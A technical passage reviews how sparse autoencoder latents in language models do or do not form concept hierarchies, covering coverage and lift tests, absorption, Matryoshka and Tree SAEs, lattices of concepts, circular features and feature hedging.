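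The lift also fails to exclude one of the false parents that Cao and colleagues found in an SAE for GPT-2 small. This latent was active on 20 percent of tokens and had no recognizable meaning. Its decoder vector lay close to the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Its coverage expected by chance was 0.2, but its actual coverage of many interpretable latents was 1, so the lift was 5.

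Some perfect scores of this kind can occur by chance because there are many candidates. If a child latent is active on only three tokens in the sample, an unrelated parent with a base rate of 20 percent has a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.008$ of being active on all three. At that rate, the 24,576 latents in this SAE would produce almost 200 perfect scores. Testing the pairs on fresh text would remove most of these, but not a parent that is active in the same contexts as the child without sharing its meaning.

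The latent for times qualified as a parent of the latent for political parties because coverage includes any activation above zero. A higher threshold would exclude this pair, but might also exclude true parents whose activations have been weakened by absorption.

Randomized families are a stricter baseline than lift. *HiPACE* built them for decoder vectors in Pythia-160M by replacing the children of WordNet categories with children from other categories. The relation it had predicted between parent and child vectors was stronger in the real families than in any of the 500 randomized sets, but a second measure of it in the last layer fell within the random range. The same substitution would show a parent's coverage of children that aren't its own.

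### Adding a test of what the latents contribute

Cao and colleagues propose a second condition, that both latents must help to reconstruct the child concept. If $d_c^{*}$ is the true vector of the child concept, and $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder vectors of the parent and child latents, the reconstruction score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^{*}\cdot d_p,\;\; d_c^{*}\cdot d_c\big).$$

The score is high only if both vectors point partly towards the child concept. A probe trained to separate the tokens on which the child latent is active from all others provides the estimate of $d_c^{*}$. Comparing the two decoder vectors can't distinguish a refinement from an unrelated latent. Among pairs with perfect coverage, their dot product averaged only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary one.

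The new condition rejects both kinds of false parent. For the ten latents that the 20-percent latent covered best, its decoder vector ranked low among all latents in similarity to the probe. The time latent scored low for the political parties but high for two more specific time latents, including one for "Monday". In a Matryoshka SAE, one latent covered two others at more than 0.98, and the condition distinguished the related one from the unrelated one.

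Coverage is still necessary. A latent for number prefixes, active on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", was more similar to the "Monday" probe than the time latent was. It would have been the better parent by the reconstruction score alone, but it doesn't cover "Monday". The reconstruction score also can't detect absorption, because a bird latent that contains the whole animal vector and the animal latent itself both point towards the bird concept, even if the animal latent never activates on birds.

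The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It silences each child whose parent is inactive, which guarantees perfect coverage. Like a Matryoshka SAE, it must also reconstruct the activation from the general layers alone. Cao and colleagues show why this helps by analyzing a single parent and child. If only the full reconstruction counts, the child latent can reconstruct the activation by itself, so an unrelated parent doesn't raise the error. If the parent must also reconstruct the activation alone, a parent that points away from the child concept does raise the error. In this simplified case, though, the parent can lower the error further by becoming a copy of the child. Having several different children presumably prevents that in practice.

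The researchers tested the result on GPT-2 small by sampling 100 parents from each SAE. A pair passed if the decoder vectors of both latents were among the five, out of 24,576, most similar to the child's probe. Pairs from Tree SAEs passed substantially more often than pairs from ordinary, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. This was true whether they took the pairs from the tree or searched for them by coverage, although pairs from the tree were slightly better. In ordinary SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also passed more often, so coverage carries some information about which latents are parents.

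The comparison is biased towards the Tree SAE, which is trained to meet the same two conditions that the test measures. Even so, some pairs in its tree violate the reconstruction condition. The SAE drops a bird latent from the reconstruction whenever the assigned parent latent is inactive, even if GPT-2 represents a bird, so the SAE's perfect coverage is not evidence about GPT-2.

The test also depends on the probe. In the idealized example, other animals give the activation $a$ and birds give $a + r$, so $r$ alone separates birds from everything else. A probe that learned exactly $r$ would have no animal component, and the true parent would fail the test. Real parents probably pass because few of the other tokens are closely related to the child, so the shared component also helps the probe. The true parent could therefore fail if the child has many common siblings.

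### Surer of the egg than of the chicken

Besides coverage, Grandien and colleagues require that when both latents are active, the parent is at least as strong as the child and the two become stronger together. They require this only on average because of cases like one they found in an SAE for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The SAE's latent for chickens had latents for roosters, hens and eggs as children, but a picture can clearly show an egg without showing that a chicken laid it.

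These examples don't show that strict implication is too demanding for kinds. "Egg" never implied "chicken", since a duck's egg is also an egg. An owl is a kind of bird, so the probability rule above rules out more confidence in "owl" than in "bird". Graded implication suits associations such as the one between eggs and chickens, and SAEs find many of these. The same hierarchy also placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings.

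But a latent's strength, unlike a probability, can be lower for a parent than for its child even when the hierarchy is perfect. Strength measures how much of a direction the activation contains, which depends on the lengths of the concept vectors. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "eagle" was at $(2,-4)$, with an animal vector of $(2,0)$ and a bird refinement of $(0,-4)$. If all decoder vectors have length one, the animal latent has a strength of 2 on "eagle" and the refinement latent has a strength of 4.

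Peng and colleagues give a second reason not to rely on relative strengths. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the strengths of a parent and a child with vectors $a_p$ and $a_c$, then for any $\mu \ge 0$

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \mu a_p).$$

Both sides give the same activation, and when the child occurs only with the parent, each latent is active on the same texts in both versions. But the parent's strength on those texts differs between versions, as does the correlation between the parent's strength and the child's. So without sparsity pressure, the data determine when a parent is active better than they determine how strongly it is active.

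Treating activity as all or nothing can hide how much of the parent's role the child latent has taken over. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent feature and kept the child's at 1.00. When the child was present and the parent feature had strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, the parent latent had strengths of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. These results are consistent with a child latent that always supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction and a parent latent that supplies the rest. Coverage counts the first two inputs as successes and the third as a failure, although the child latent has taken over most of the parent's role in all three. Grandien and colleagues describe a related pattern, soft absorption, in which the parent latent weakens as the child latent grows stronger. They found that Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to it.

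Comparing the parent latent with a probe for the parent concept on the same activations avoids both problems. The probe measures how much of the parent direction is present, so the comparison doesn't depend on the child's strength or on a threshold. In another of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the child occurred with the parent 95 percent of the time and alone otherwise. The parent latent had a strength of 1.00 on the parent alone, 0.67 on parent and child together, and 0 on the child alone. Its coverage of the child was 95 percent, matching the true rate, even though it lost a third of its strength whenever the two occurred together.

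## Concept structures that are not trees

Most of the tests described so far used data in which each concept has only one parent, as in a tree. Real concepts can have several parents, combine independent attributes, lie on a line or a circle, or share a word with an unrelated concept.

The consequences depend on whether the dictionary is flat (an ordinary SAE), nested (a Matryoshka SAE), or parent-gated. In a parent-gated dictionary, such as Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE or the design by Muchane and colleagues, a latent can be active only when its one assigned parent is active.

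### Several parents for one concept

WordNet lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Neither contains the other, since wolves are canines and cats are domestic animals.

Hierarchical orthogonality is compatible with this, because the theorem behind it assumes only that one set of words contains another. For example, let

$$v_{\text{animal}} = (2,0,0),\quad v_{\text{canine}} = (2,1,0),\quad v_{\text{domestic}} = (2,0,1),\quad v_{\text{dog}} = (2,1,1).$$

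The step from "canine" to "dog" is $(0,0,1)$, and the step from "domestic animal" to "dog" is $(0,1,0)$. Each step is perpendicular to the vector of the parent it starts from. The "dog" vector is the animal vector plus both steps. Adding the two full parent vectors would give $(4,1,1)$, which counts the animal part twice.

A nested dictionary can represent dogs as both canines and domestic animals with an animal latent and two refinement latents, all active on dogs. A flat dictionary can too, but a single dog latent with the vector $(2,1,1)$ can replace all three, so each additional parent strengthens the incentive for absorption. A parent-gated dictionary must place the dog latent under one parent. If that parent is "domestic animal", the dog latent is inactive on a text about feral dogs whenever the domestic latent is. The dictionary always loses the link to the other parent, but it may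 keep the information because the canine latent can still be active. Shen and colleagues avoid having to choose one parent by learning how many parents a latent has.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that concepts form a lattice instead of a tree. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with embedding $v$ has the attribute if $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold, so adding attributes makes the region smaller. A concept with the attributes of both "canine" and "domestic animal" falls under both. In a lattice, any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept that falls under both, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both.

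Xiong proves that embeddings, directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. But this is true of any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, so it would hold for random vectors as well. The evidence about models comes from comparisons with WordNet, for which GPT-4o supplied the attributes and decided which concepts have them. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attribute scores predicted which concepts fall under which with an F1 of 0.57 to 0.77, compared with at most 0.51 for random directions. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

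These predictions allow a concept to have several parents but don't show that models represent them. The test of meets comes closer to showing this, and Xiong's method ranked the correct meet higher than simpler methods did. However, a meet should have all the attributes of each concept, and the formula takes the smaller of the two concepts' scores on each attribute. For "bird" and "predator", it would give feathers the predator's low score. Some of the published examples also look like similar concepts instead of intersections. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" was horse, pony, stallion and mare, none of which is a zebra.

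### A lattice of SAE latents

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applies the same algebra to SAEs. The researchers described each latent in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by which of the 168,964 vocabulary tokens in the first-letter task activate it. They placed one latent below another if at least 70 percent of the first latent's tokens also activate the second.

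Each human concept was matched to the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 percent of the concept's tokens. The latent for the first letter B was typically also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning was closer to "B near the start". As a result, two-letter prefixes often had two parents, the latents for their first and second letters. In one SAE, the prefix "tw" was placed under W instead of T because the W latent also covered it and was more selective. Overall, 96 percent of prefixes fell under the latent for their first letter, and 44 percent also fell under the one for their second.

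Of 58,104 cases in which one human concept contains another, only 0.8 percent had latents nested in the same way. In 39 percent both concepts had the same latent, and in 29 percent neither latent lay below the other. For word lists such as weekdays within "time", neither latent lay below the other in 60 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for random subsets of the same size. The broader concept's latent usually still covered the narrower concept, so absorption is not the main reason for the lack of nesting. However, the narrower concept's latent was also active on many tokens elsewhere.

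The researchers then started from the latents and tested whether a latent's upper latent, the most selective one above it, stands for a more general concept. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a rule for each latent from sample tokens. A pair of latents passed if, on held-out tokens, the upper latent's rule accepted the lower latent's tokens and the lower latent's rule rejected the upper latent's other tokens.

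| Tokens that activate the upper latent | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% |

For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay below one for news media. When the researchers replaced the upper latent with an unrelated one of the same size, no pair passed. But 87 percent of the lower latents had an upper latent in the widest group, so most inclusions between latents don't mean that one concept is a kind of the other.

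The intersection of two latents, meaning the tokens that activate both, can also be meaningful. The researchers examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance. A short rule described the shared tokens well, with an F1 above 0.7 on held-out tokens, for 31 percent of the pairs, compared with 1 to 4 percent for tokens that activated only one of the two latents. For example, a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for words meaning "old" shared words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". Such a concept has two parents and, in almost all cases, no latent of its own. However, co-activation doesn't guarantee meaning, since six of the intersections had no recognizable pattern.

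The study also casts doubt on whether absorption needs a parent and a child. None of the 7,067 latents that had absorbed part of a letter's role lay below that letter's main latent. This is partly automatic, because absorption stops the main latent from activating on tokens the two would otherwise share. About half of the tokens activating these latents didn't begin with the letter, which is more informative. In one SAE, a latent for the sequence "st" had absorbed 306 tokens from the S latent but was also active on "estanding" and "isStatic". "Starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither is a subset of the other. Nesting would protect the S latent only if the "st" latent were in a later block.

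The experiments show that flat dictionaries don't reproduce human concept trees, but they don't test Matryoshka SAEs, because all 36 SAEs were flat. The tokens also came without ordinary surrounding text, so the experiments mostly reveal latents for spelling and word form.

### Attributes that cut across each other

"King" differs from "queen" in gender and from "man" in royalty, and neither attribute is a kind of the other. Let $m$ be what the four words have in common, $g$ the vector for "female" and $r$ the vector for "royal":

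$$\text{man} = m,\quad \text{woman} = m+g,\quad \text{king} = m+r,\quad \text{queen} = m+g+r.$$

The step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", so the four points form a parallelogram. If the SAE's constant supplies $m$ and the four words are equally common, a dictionary could represent them in these ways:

| Word | Factored | Combined | Tree split by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
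| man | none | none | male, male commoner |
| woman | female | female | female, female commoner |
| king | royal | royal | male, male royal |
| queen | female, royal | queen | female, female royal |
| Latents needed | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Active on average | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

The tree needs four leaves, and its top split is arbitrary, since royalty could equally well come first. With gender on top, no latent represents royalty in general. Instead, the vector $r$ appears twice, in the steps from "male" to "male royal" and from "female" to "female royal". Identical refinement vectors in separate branches are therefore a sign of a second attribute that the tree doesn't represent separately. Ten binary attributes need 1,024 leaves in a tree but only ten latents if factored.

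Training a flat dictionary favors the combined version, which has the fewest active latents. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition and give the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for red and triangles. As with absorption, nesting discourages it only if the combined latent is in a later block. If $g$ and $r$ have length one and are at right angles, silencing both attribute latents on "queen" leaves the earlier prefix with a squared error of 2 on a quarter of the inputs.

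A different problem arises when the first block has room for only one latent. A latent for "female" or "royal" alone leaves an average squared error of 0.5 in that prefix, while a latent halfway between them leaves 0.25, so this error term is lower for a blend that represents neither attribute. A parent-gated dictionary can keep both attributes side by side at the top level, and has a problem only if it also learns a "queen" latent, which must go under one of them.

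Bussmann and colleagues report less composition in Matryoshka SAEs, based on lower similarity between decoder vectors. But less absorption would also lower the similarity, since a bird latent would no longer contain the animal vector. The lattice study gives more direct evidence of factoring, although its SAEs were flat. A token can have a capital letter, a leading space, both or neither. No single latent in any of the 36 SAEs had an F1 above 0.7 for tokens with both, but the intersection of two latents did in 36 percent of the SAEs.

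Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for parallelograms, which they call crystals, in Gemma-2-2B. They computed the differences between pairs of vectors and clustered them, which should group pairs that are related in the same way. They first searched SAE decoder vectors and found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's activations for related words, such as countries and their capitals, and again found poor parallelograms. In the earliest layer, the direction of greatest variation corresponded to word length, which distorted the parallelogram formed by "Austria", "Vienna", "Switzerland" and "Bern".

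Projecting out such distractions with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. This method uses the relation labels to select the directions that best separate the relations, so some of the improvement comes from the method itself. Repeating the projection with shuffled labels would show how much. The improvement was also in the activations, so it doesn't establish that SAE latents form crystals.

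On a larger scale, Li and colleagues grouped the latents of one SAE by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch of text. When they used two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English prose. Latents in the same group also had similar decoder vectors far more often than expected by chance. These groups reflect the kind of document rather than the kind of thing a word names, so a latent can belong to one of them and also have a place in a hierarchy of concepts.

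### Values on a line or a circle

A tree can record that Monday is a kind of day, but not that Sunday comes just before it. Any split of the week into two runs of consecutive days, such as working days and the weekend, separates two pairs of neighboring days.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they are independent, and dog breeds are reducible because they exclude each other. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position to two values, and both positions are usually nonzero.

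Researchers clustered sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with similar decoder vectors and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B.

They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a circular arrangement doesn't imply that a model can calculate with it.

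For the intervention, Engels and colleagues found the plane in which the activations at the day token form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the token's entire activation. So two dimensions were nearly enough, whereas seven unordered days, all equally far apart, would need six.

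The plane from the SAE cluster also worked in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where the new answer led the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers applied both planes to layer 6, the lead was 2.32 logits for the SAE plane and disappeared for the fitted plane.

In a further test, they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. Comparing the activation with seven evenly spaced directions would give the same result, so this doesn't prove that the model treats the circle as continuous. There is better evidence in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay between Monday and Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether more exist.

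A flat dictionary tends to split a circle into pieces. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, but most points need two of them. With seven latents, one for each day of the week, each day needs only one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents covering it grew. They warn that large SAEs may use latents this way instead of learning rarer features.

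Nesting doesn't seem to stop SAEs from splitting a curved concept across many latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries are nested. They tested the SAEs on days, years, colors, temperatures and other concepts whose values vary along a curve or surface. No small group of latents reconstructed a whole curve. Many partly redundant latents each covered a stretch of it, and reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that the curve's dimensions would require. The main measurement averages over the types of SAE, so it doesn't show whether nesting helps a little.

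The years also show that continuous and cross-cutting structure can occur together. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit of a year, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. The year 1987 is thus grouped with 1977 and 1997 by its last digit and with the rest of the 1980s by its decade.

In a parent-gated dictionary, a "day" latent could have seven children. This works for the seven names, but "very late on Monday" would need both the Monday and Tuesday latents to be active. Muchane and colleagues' design allows only one child of a parent to be active at a time. The order of the days would also be only implicit in the decoder vectors. Bhalla and colleagues therefore suggest grouping latents after training. For days, colors and temperatures, statistics on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, identified the groups better than the similarity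 of decoder vectors, which Engels and colleagues had used.

### Words with several senses

WordNet has a separate entry for each sense of "crane", but a list of bird words and a list of machine words would contain the same token. That token has only one vector at the output layer, which would need the full dot product with both category vectors, as if a crane were both a bird and a machine. A word with two senses therefore looks the same at the output layer as a concept with two parent categories.

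Activations can distinguish a concept with two parents from a word with two meanings. A text about a dog should activate the latents for both "canine" and "domestic animal", while a text about a crane should activate the latent for either "bird" or "machine". Both parent latents would therefore be active almost every time a dog latent is, giving each a coverage near 1. For a latent that responds to the word "crane", the coverages of "bird" and "machine" would instead add up to about 1.

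A flat or nested dictionary can represent a word like "crane" by combining a latent for the word with whichever category latent fits the text, or by learning a separate latent for each sense. Sparsity favors separate latents, because a latent for one sense can also absorb its category. A parent-gated dictionary that puts the "crane" latent under "bird" cannot activate it in texts about construction, so it needs another "crane" latent under "machine".

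The experiments provide little evidence about which of these happens, because Nava and Wyart removed ambiguous words and the lattice study used prompts that didn't indicate the intended sense. A latent active on seemingly unrelated tokens doesn't necessarily have several meanings. In the lattice study, the latent active on "bean" and "getBean" has one meaning, "B near the start", for which people have no common word.

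### Where trees remain useful

A tree that keeps only one of a concept's parents leaves out true links but adds no false ones, so tests on pruned versions of WordNet remain valid for the links they contain. Trees can also be good local approximations. The lattice study supports this for SAEs, since most pairs passed its test when the upper latent was specific. The failures were concentrated among broad latents, which would form the top levels of a tree.

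The lattice study recommends SAEs structured as lattices or graphs. Prefix nesting already lets a concept have several parents, because its loss doesn't tie latents to one another.

Bussmann and colleagues have not tested nesting on concepts with several parents. Their artificial data form a strict tree, in which each feature can be present only when its single parent is, and the Matryoshka SAE recovered that tree almost perfectly. They list poorer reconstruction, about 50 percent more training time and a reliance on automated measures as limitations, but do not mention concepts with several parents. Their experiment therefore does not show what the same SAE would learn from data in which the concept "dog" has two parents or gender cuts across royalty.

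## What decides the order of latents in a Matryoshka dictionary

The Matryoshka loss measures squared error, not generality, so general concepts come first only if putting them first lowers the error most. For orthogonal features, a short calculation shows when this happens and also shows that a child concept can come before its parent.

### Frequency times squared strength

Suppose that feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength $s_i$, and that all feature vectors have length one and are at right angles. If a prefix has no latent for the feature, the squared error rises by $s_i^2$ on every token where the feature is active. A latent for it therefore lowers the average error of each prefix that contains it by

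$$\text{score}_i = p_i\,s_i^2.$$

With $n$ blocks, a latent in block $k$ belongs to $n-k+1$ prefixes. The total reduction is

$$\sum_i (n-k_i+1)\,p_i\,s_i^2,$$

which is largest when the latents with the highest scores are in the earliest blocks. Weighting the prefixes differently doesn't change this order as long as all weights are positive. Some invented numbers show what the rule implies:

| Feature | Share of tokens | Strength | Score |
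|---|---|---|---|
| closing bracket | 5% | 3 | 0.45 |
| dog (refinement of animal) | 1.2% | 4 | 0.19 |
| animal | 2% | 2 | 0.08 |
| owl (refinement of animal) | 0.05% | 4 | 0.008 |

The bracket latent comes first, although it is a narrow feature. "Dog" also comes before "animal". With five blocks, putting "animal" in the first block and "dog" in the last adds 0.77 to the loss, because the dog error remains in four of the five terms. Putting "dog" in the first and "animal" in the last adds only 0.32.

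Putting the dog latent before the animal latent also makes nesting encourage absorption instead of preventing it. The early prefixes now have a dog latent but no animal latent, so their error falls if the dog latent's vector includes the animal part. The dog latent's score then rises to $0.012 \times (16+4) = 0.24$, while the animal latent is useful only on other animals and has a score of $0.008 \times 4 = 0.03$.

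The rule resembles an older result. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) proves that a nested autoencoder with a linear decoder and orthonormal vectors recovers the principal components of its inputs, in order of decreasing variance. *SAE++* (2026) simplifies the Matryoshka objective in a similar way, so that each prefix projects the activation onto the space spanned by its decoder vectors. It also defines semantic mismatch, which measures how far this space differs from the one the level is supposed to capture. This measure is necessary because a prefix can have the lowest possible error and still capture the wrong level.

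### When a parent comes before its child

If a child never occurs without its parent, it can't be active on more tokens than the parent. With equal strengths, the parent's score is then at least as high as the child's, and the order matches generality along every branch. With unequal strengths, the parent comes first if

$$\frac{s_{\text{child}}}{s_{\text{parent}}} < \frac{1}{\sqrt{P(\text{child}\mid\text{parent})}}.$$

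In the example, 60 percent of animal tokens involve dogs, so "dog" comes first if it is more than 1.29 times as strong as "animal". A child that accounts for only 5 percent of its parent's tokens would have to be about 4.5 times as strong as the parent to come first. A child is therefore most likely to come before its parent when it accounts for most of the parent's tokens.

No such rule applies across branches. A general concept that is rare in the training text, such as "mineral", can come after narrow but common features, even if all strengths are equal. A reader can infer that a latent in an early block removes a lot of error, but not that it is more general than the latents after it.

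The calculation makes several simplifications. If a feature's strength varies, the average of its square replaces $s_i^2$, so occasional very strong activations count heavily. The SAE's constant already reconstructs the average activation, which reduces the score to $p_i(1-p_i)s_i^2$ when the strength is fixed. A feature that is always on is in that sense the most general, but it would score zero. The calculation also ignores the limit on active latents. Modeling that limit as a penalty of $\lambda$ per activation changes the score to $p_i(s_i^2-\lambda)$, which favors strong features over frequent ones. At $\lambda = 3$, "animal" falls to 0.02 and "dog" only to 0.16. Finally, training may not reach the best arrangement, and a latent may not correspond to a single feature if feature vectors overlap or the SAE has too few latents.

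### Block sizes

Before training, the experimenter chooses where each block ends. Even a perfect ranking of features would not determine these boundaries. Bussmann and colleagues compared versions with three, five and ten blocks. Three blocks gave more absorption, while ten gave slightly less but made the reconstructions and the latents' interpretability worse. They concluded that the exact number isn't critical. This conclusion is reasonable for choosing a useful SAE, but it also means that the boundaries don't correspond to levels the researchers found in the model.

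Some experimenters take the block sizes from the hierarchy they hope to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets them to 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in a dataset of species images.

The choice of block sizes affects what the latents represent. If the first block has more latents than there are top-level concepts, it will also include some child concepts, and nesting won't prevent absorption between them and their parents. If it has too few, several concepts have to share a latent.

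### If variance runs from coarse to fine

The order could still come from the model. If activations vary most along broad distinctions and less along fine ones, sorting latents by how much they reduce reconstruction error recovers the taxonomy, and the experimenter adds only the boundaries between blocks. Nava and Wyart proved this for word vectors computed from idealized co-occurrence statistics. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) gives a related reason. Hierarchically structured data contain patterns that differ in strength, as measured by their singular values, and these values determine when a deep linear network learns each distinction.

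Two differences make these results hard to apply to a Matryoshka SAE. First, a principal direction can have plants at one end and animals at the other, but an SAE latent can't have a negative strength, so the dictionary needs separate latents for the two ends. Second, an SAE trains on running text, where common words count more often. In the seven-word tree described earlier, where every word counted once, the plant-animal direction had an eigenvalue of 2.71 and the bird-fish direction 1.80. If "bird" and "fish" occurred twice as often as the other five words, the bird-fish eigenvalue would double to 3.60 while the plant-animal eigenvalue would rise only to about 3.1, so the finer distinction would come first.

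The best case therefore requires that word vectors be arranged hierarchically and that coarse distinctions account for more variance than fine ones. The variance condition must hold after weighting each word by its frequency, and in the layer the SAE is trained on.

### A toy tree and its small errors

Artificial data make it possible to compare a dictionary with the true features. Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on an artificial tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. The SAE, which had one latent for each feature and randomly drawn prefixes, recovered the tree almost perfectly.

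The features in this test are either present or absent and don't differ in strength, so every parent scores at least as high as its children. This is the case where sorting by error gives the right order within a branch.

Small errors remained. Parent latents consistently contained a little of their children's vectors, and child latents contained small negative amounts of their siblings' vectors. In a forum discussion of an early version of the experiment, one reader reproduced this with a single parent and two children. The reader found that an ordinary SAE with only one latent learned the same mixture, so the problem arises in the narrow first prefix. Another participant included every possible prefix in each training step, and the mixing remained.

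A calculation with the reader's probabilities shows why. Suppose that 40 percent of animal texts are about birds, 40 percent about fish and 20 percent about neither, with activations $a + r_1$, $a + r_2$ and $a$. All three vectors have length one and are at right angles, and animals are rare enough for the SAE's constant to make little difference. If the first block has a single latent with the vector $a$, the average squared error on animal texts is 0.80. The best vector is the first principal direction,

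$$\ell \propto a + 0.43\,(r_1 + r_2),$$

which lowers the error to 0.46. After scaling to length one, its cosine is 0.86 with the animal vector and 0.36 with each refinement. On a text about birds, this latent also adds some of the fish refinement, which a later bird latent must remove. The part left for the bird latent is

$$(a+r_1) - \big(\ell\cdot(a+r_1)\big)\,\ell \;\approx\; -0.05\,a + 0.55\,r_1 - 0.45\,r_2.$$

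This has the same pattern as the toy results, with a negative sibling component, but the effect is much larger here because the first block has only one latent and the children are very common.

The participants disagreed about whether the mixing is an error. One pointed out that the inputs form three groups of similar activations, and that a latent for all three could reasonably point somewhere between them. Another replied that an SAE should recover the true features, at least in a toy setting. The mixed vector lies between the groups, since it is almost the same as the average animal activation, $a + 0.4(r_1+r_2)$. But in Park and colleagues' theory, the animal vector has the same dot product with every animal, whereas the mixed latent has a strength of 1.22 on birds and fish and 0.86 on other animals.

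### Mixing without a hierarchy

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues studied this mixing systematically and showed that it can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately and puts some of both into one latent. Unlike absorption, hedging results from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower SAEs.

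They trained SAEs with one latent on two features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present in 25 percent of inputs, and they varied how often the second occurred with and without it:

| Relation | Second feature when the first is present | Second feature when the first is absent | Second feature's component in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 20% | 20% | none |
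| child of the first | 20% | 0% | about a quarter of the first's |
| positively correlated | 20% | 10% | positive, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | negative |

In the independent case, the SAE's constant absorbed the average of the second feature instead. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated without a hierarchy. When one feature is a child of the other, a stronger penalty makes no difference, because adding some of the child's vector to the parent's latent doesn't make that latent active on more inputs.

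A linear version of this SAE would learn the first principal direction, which can be calculated from the covariances. In that direction, the second feature's component is 0.25 times the first's for the child feature, in line with the experiment, and 0.23 times for the positively correlated feature. These values are almost the same, so a later latent whose vector overlaps with an early one's may stand for a more specific concept or for one that just tends to occur in the same texts.

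With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both correlated pairs correctly. A Matryoshka SAE can't avoid the problem this way, because its early prefixes are narrow by design. Nesting therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by multiplying the loss of the inner prefix by a coefficient $\beta$. Their toy data had one parent and three equally common children, and the inner prefix had a single latent. With a very high $\beta$, the parent latent contained its children's vectors, and at $\beta = 0$ it showed absorption. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects roughly canceled, and the SAE was nearly perfect.

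This balance depends on the children being equally common. When they occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, the best single value, about 0.17, left slight absorption for the rarest child and slight hedging for the most common one. The experiment also provides no evidence about order, because the researchers started training from the correct solution, with the parent already first, to see how each loss would change it.

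### Matching pursuit on 20 concepts

If narrow prefixes cause the mixing, separating levels another way might avoid it. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues propose a matching-pursuit SAE, which has no prefixes and chooses its latents one at a time. The residual starts as the whole activation. At each step, the SAE finds the decoder vector with the largest dot product with the residual and subtracts that latent's contribution. The new residual is orthogonal to the vector just chosen, so the next latent describes something that the last one did not.

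This orders the latents separately for each activation instead of once for the whole dictionary, and the order depends on their strength. On a text about dogs with the activation $2a + 4r$, the procedure would select the dog refinement before the animal latent. The SAE may separate the levels correctly, but its steps don't run from general to specific.

Costa and colleagues compared it with ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on the two-level tree of 20 concepts described earlier. They drew the strengths of all concepts from the same distribution, with a mean of 1.5. Parents with children appeared in 20 percent of inputs, parents without children in 5 percent, and each child in about 4 percent. The score therefore puts parents first again. They also varied how similar siblings' vectors were.

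When siblings were at right angles, the ordinary SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE avoided it in some runs but not others, and in the successful runs its sibling vectors had negative cosines, as expected from the calculation with birds and fish. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the vectors and their strengths exactly. It did so again when the similarity between siblings was 0.3, while the Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but lost that similarity. At 0.6, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the similarity only partly. At 0.9, all the SAEs did badly, and the matching-pursuit SAE kept the levels apart but represented the siblings poorly.

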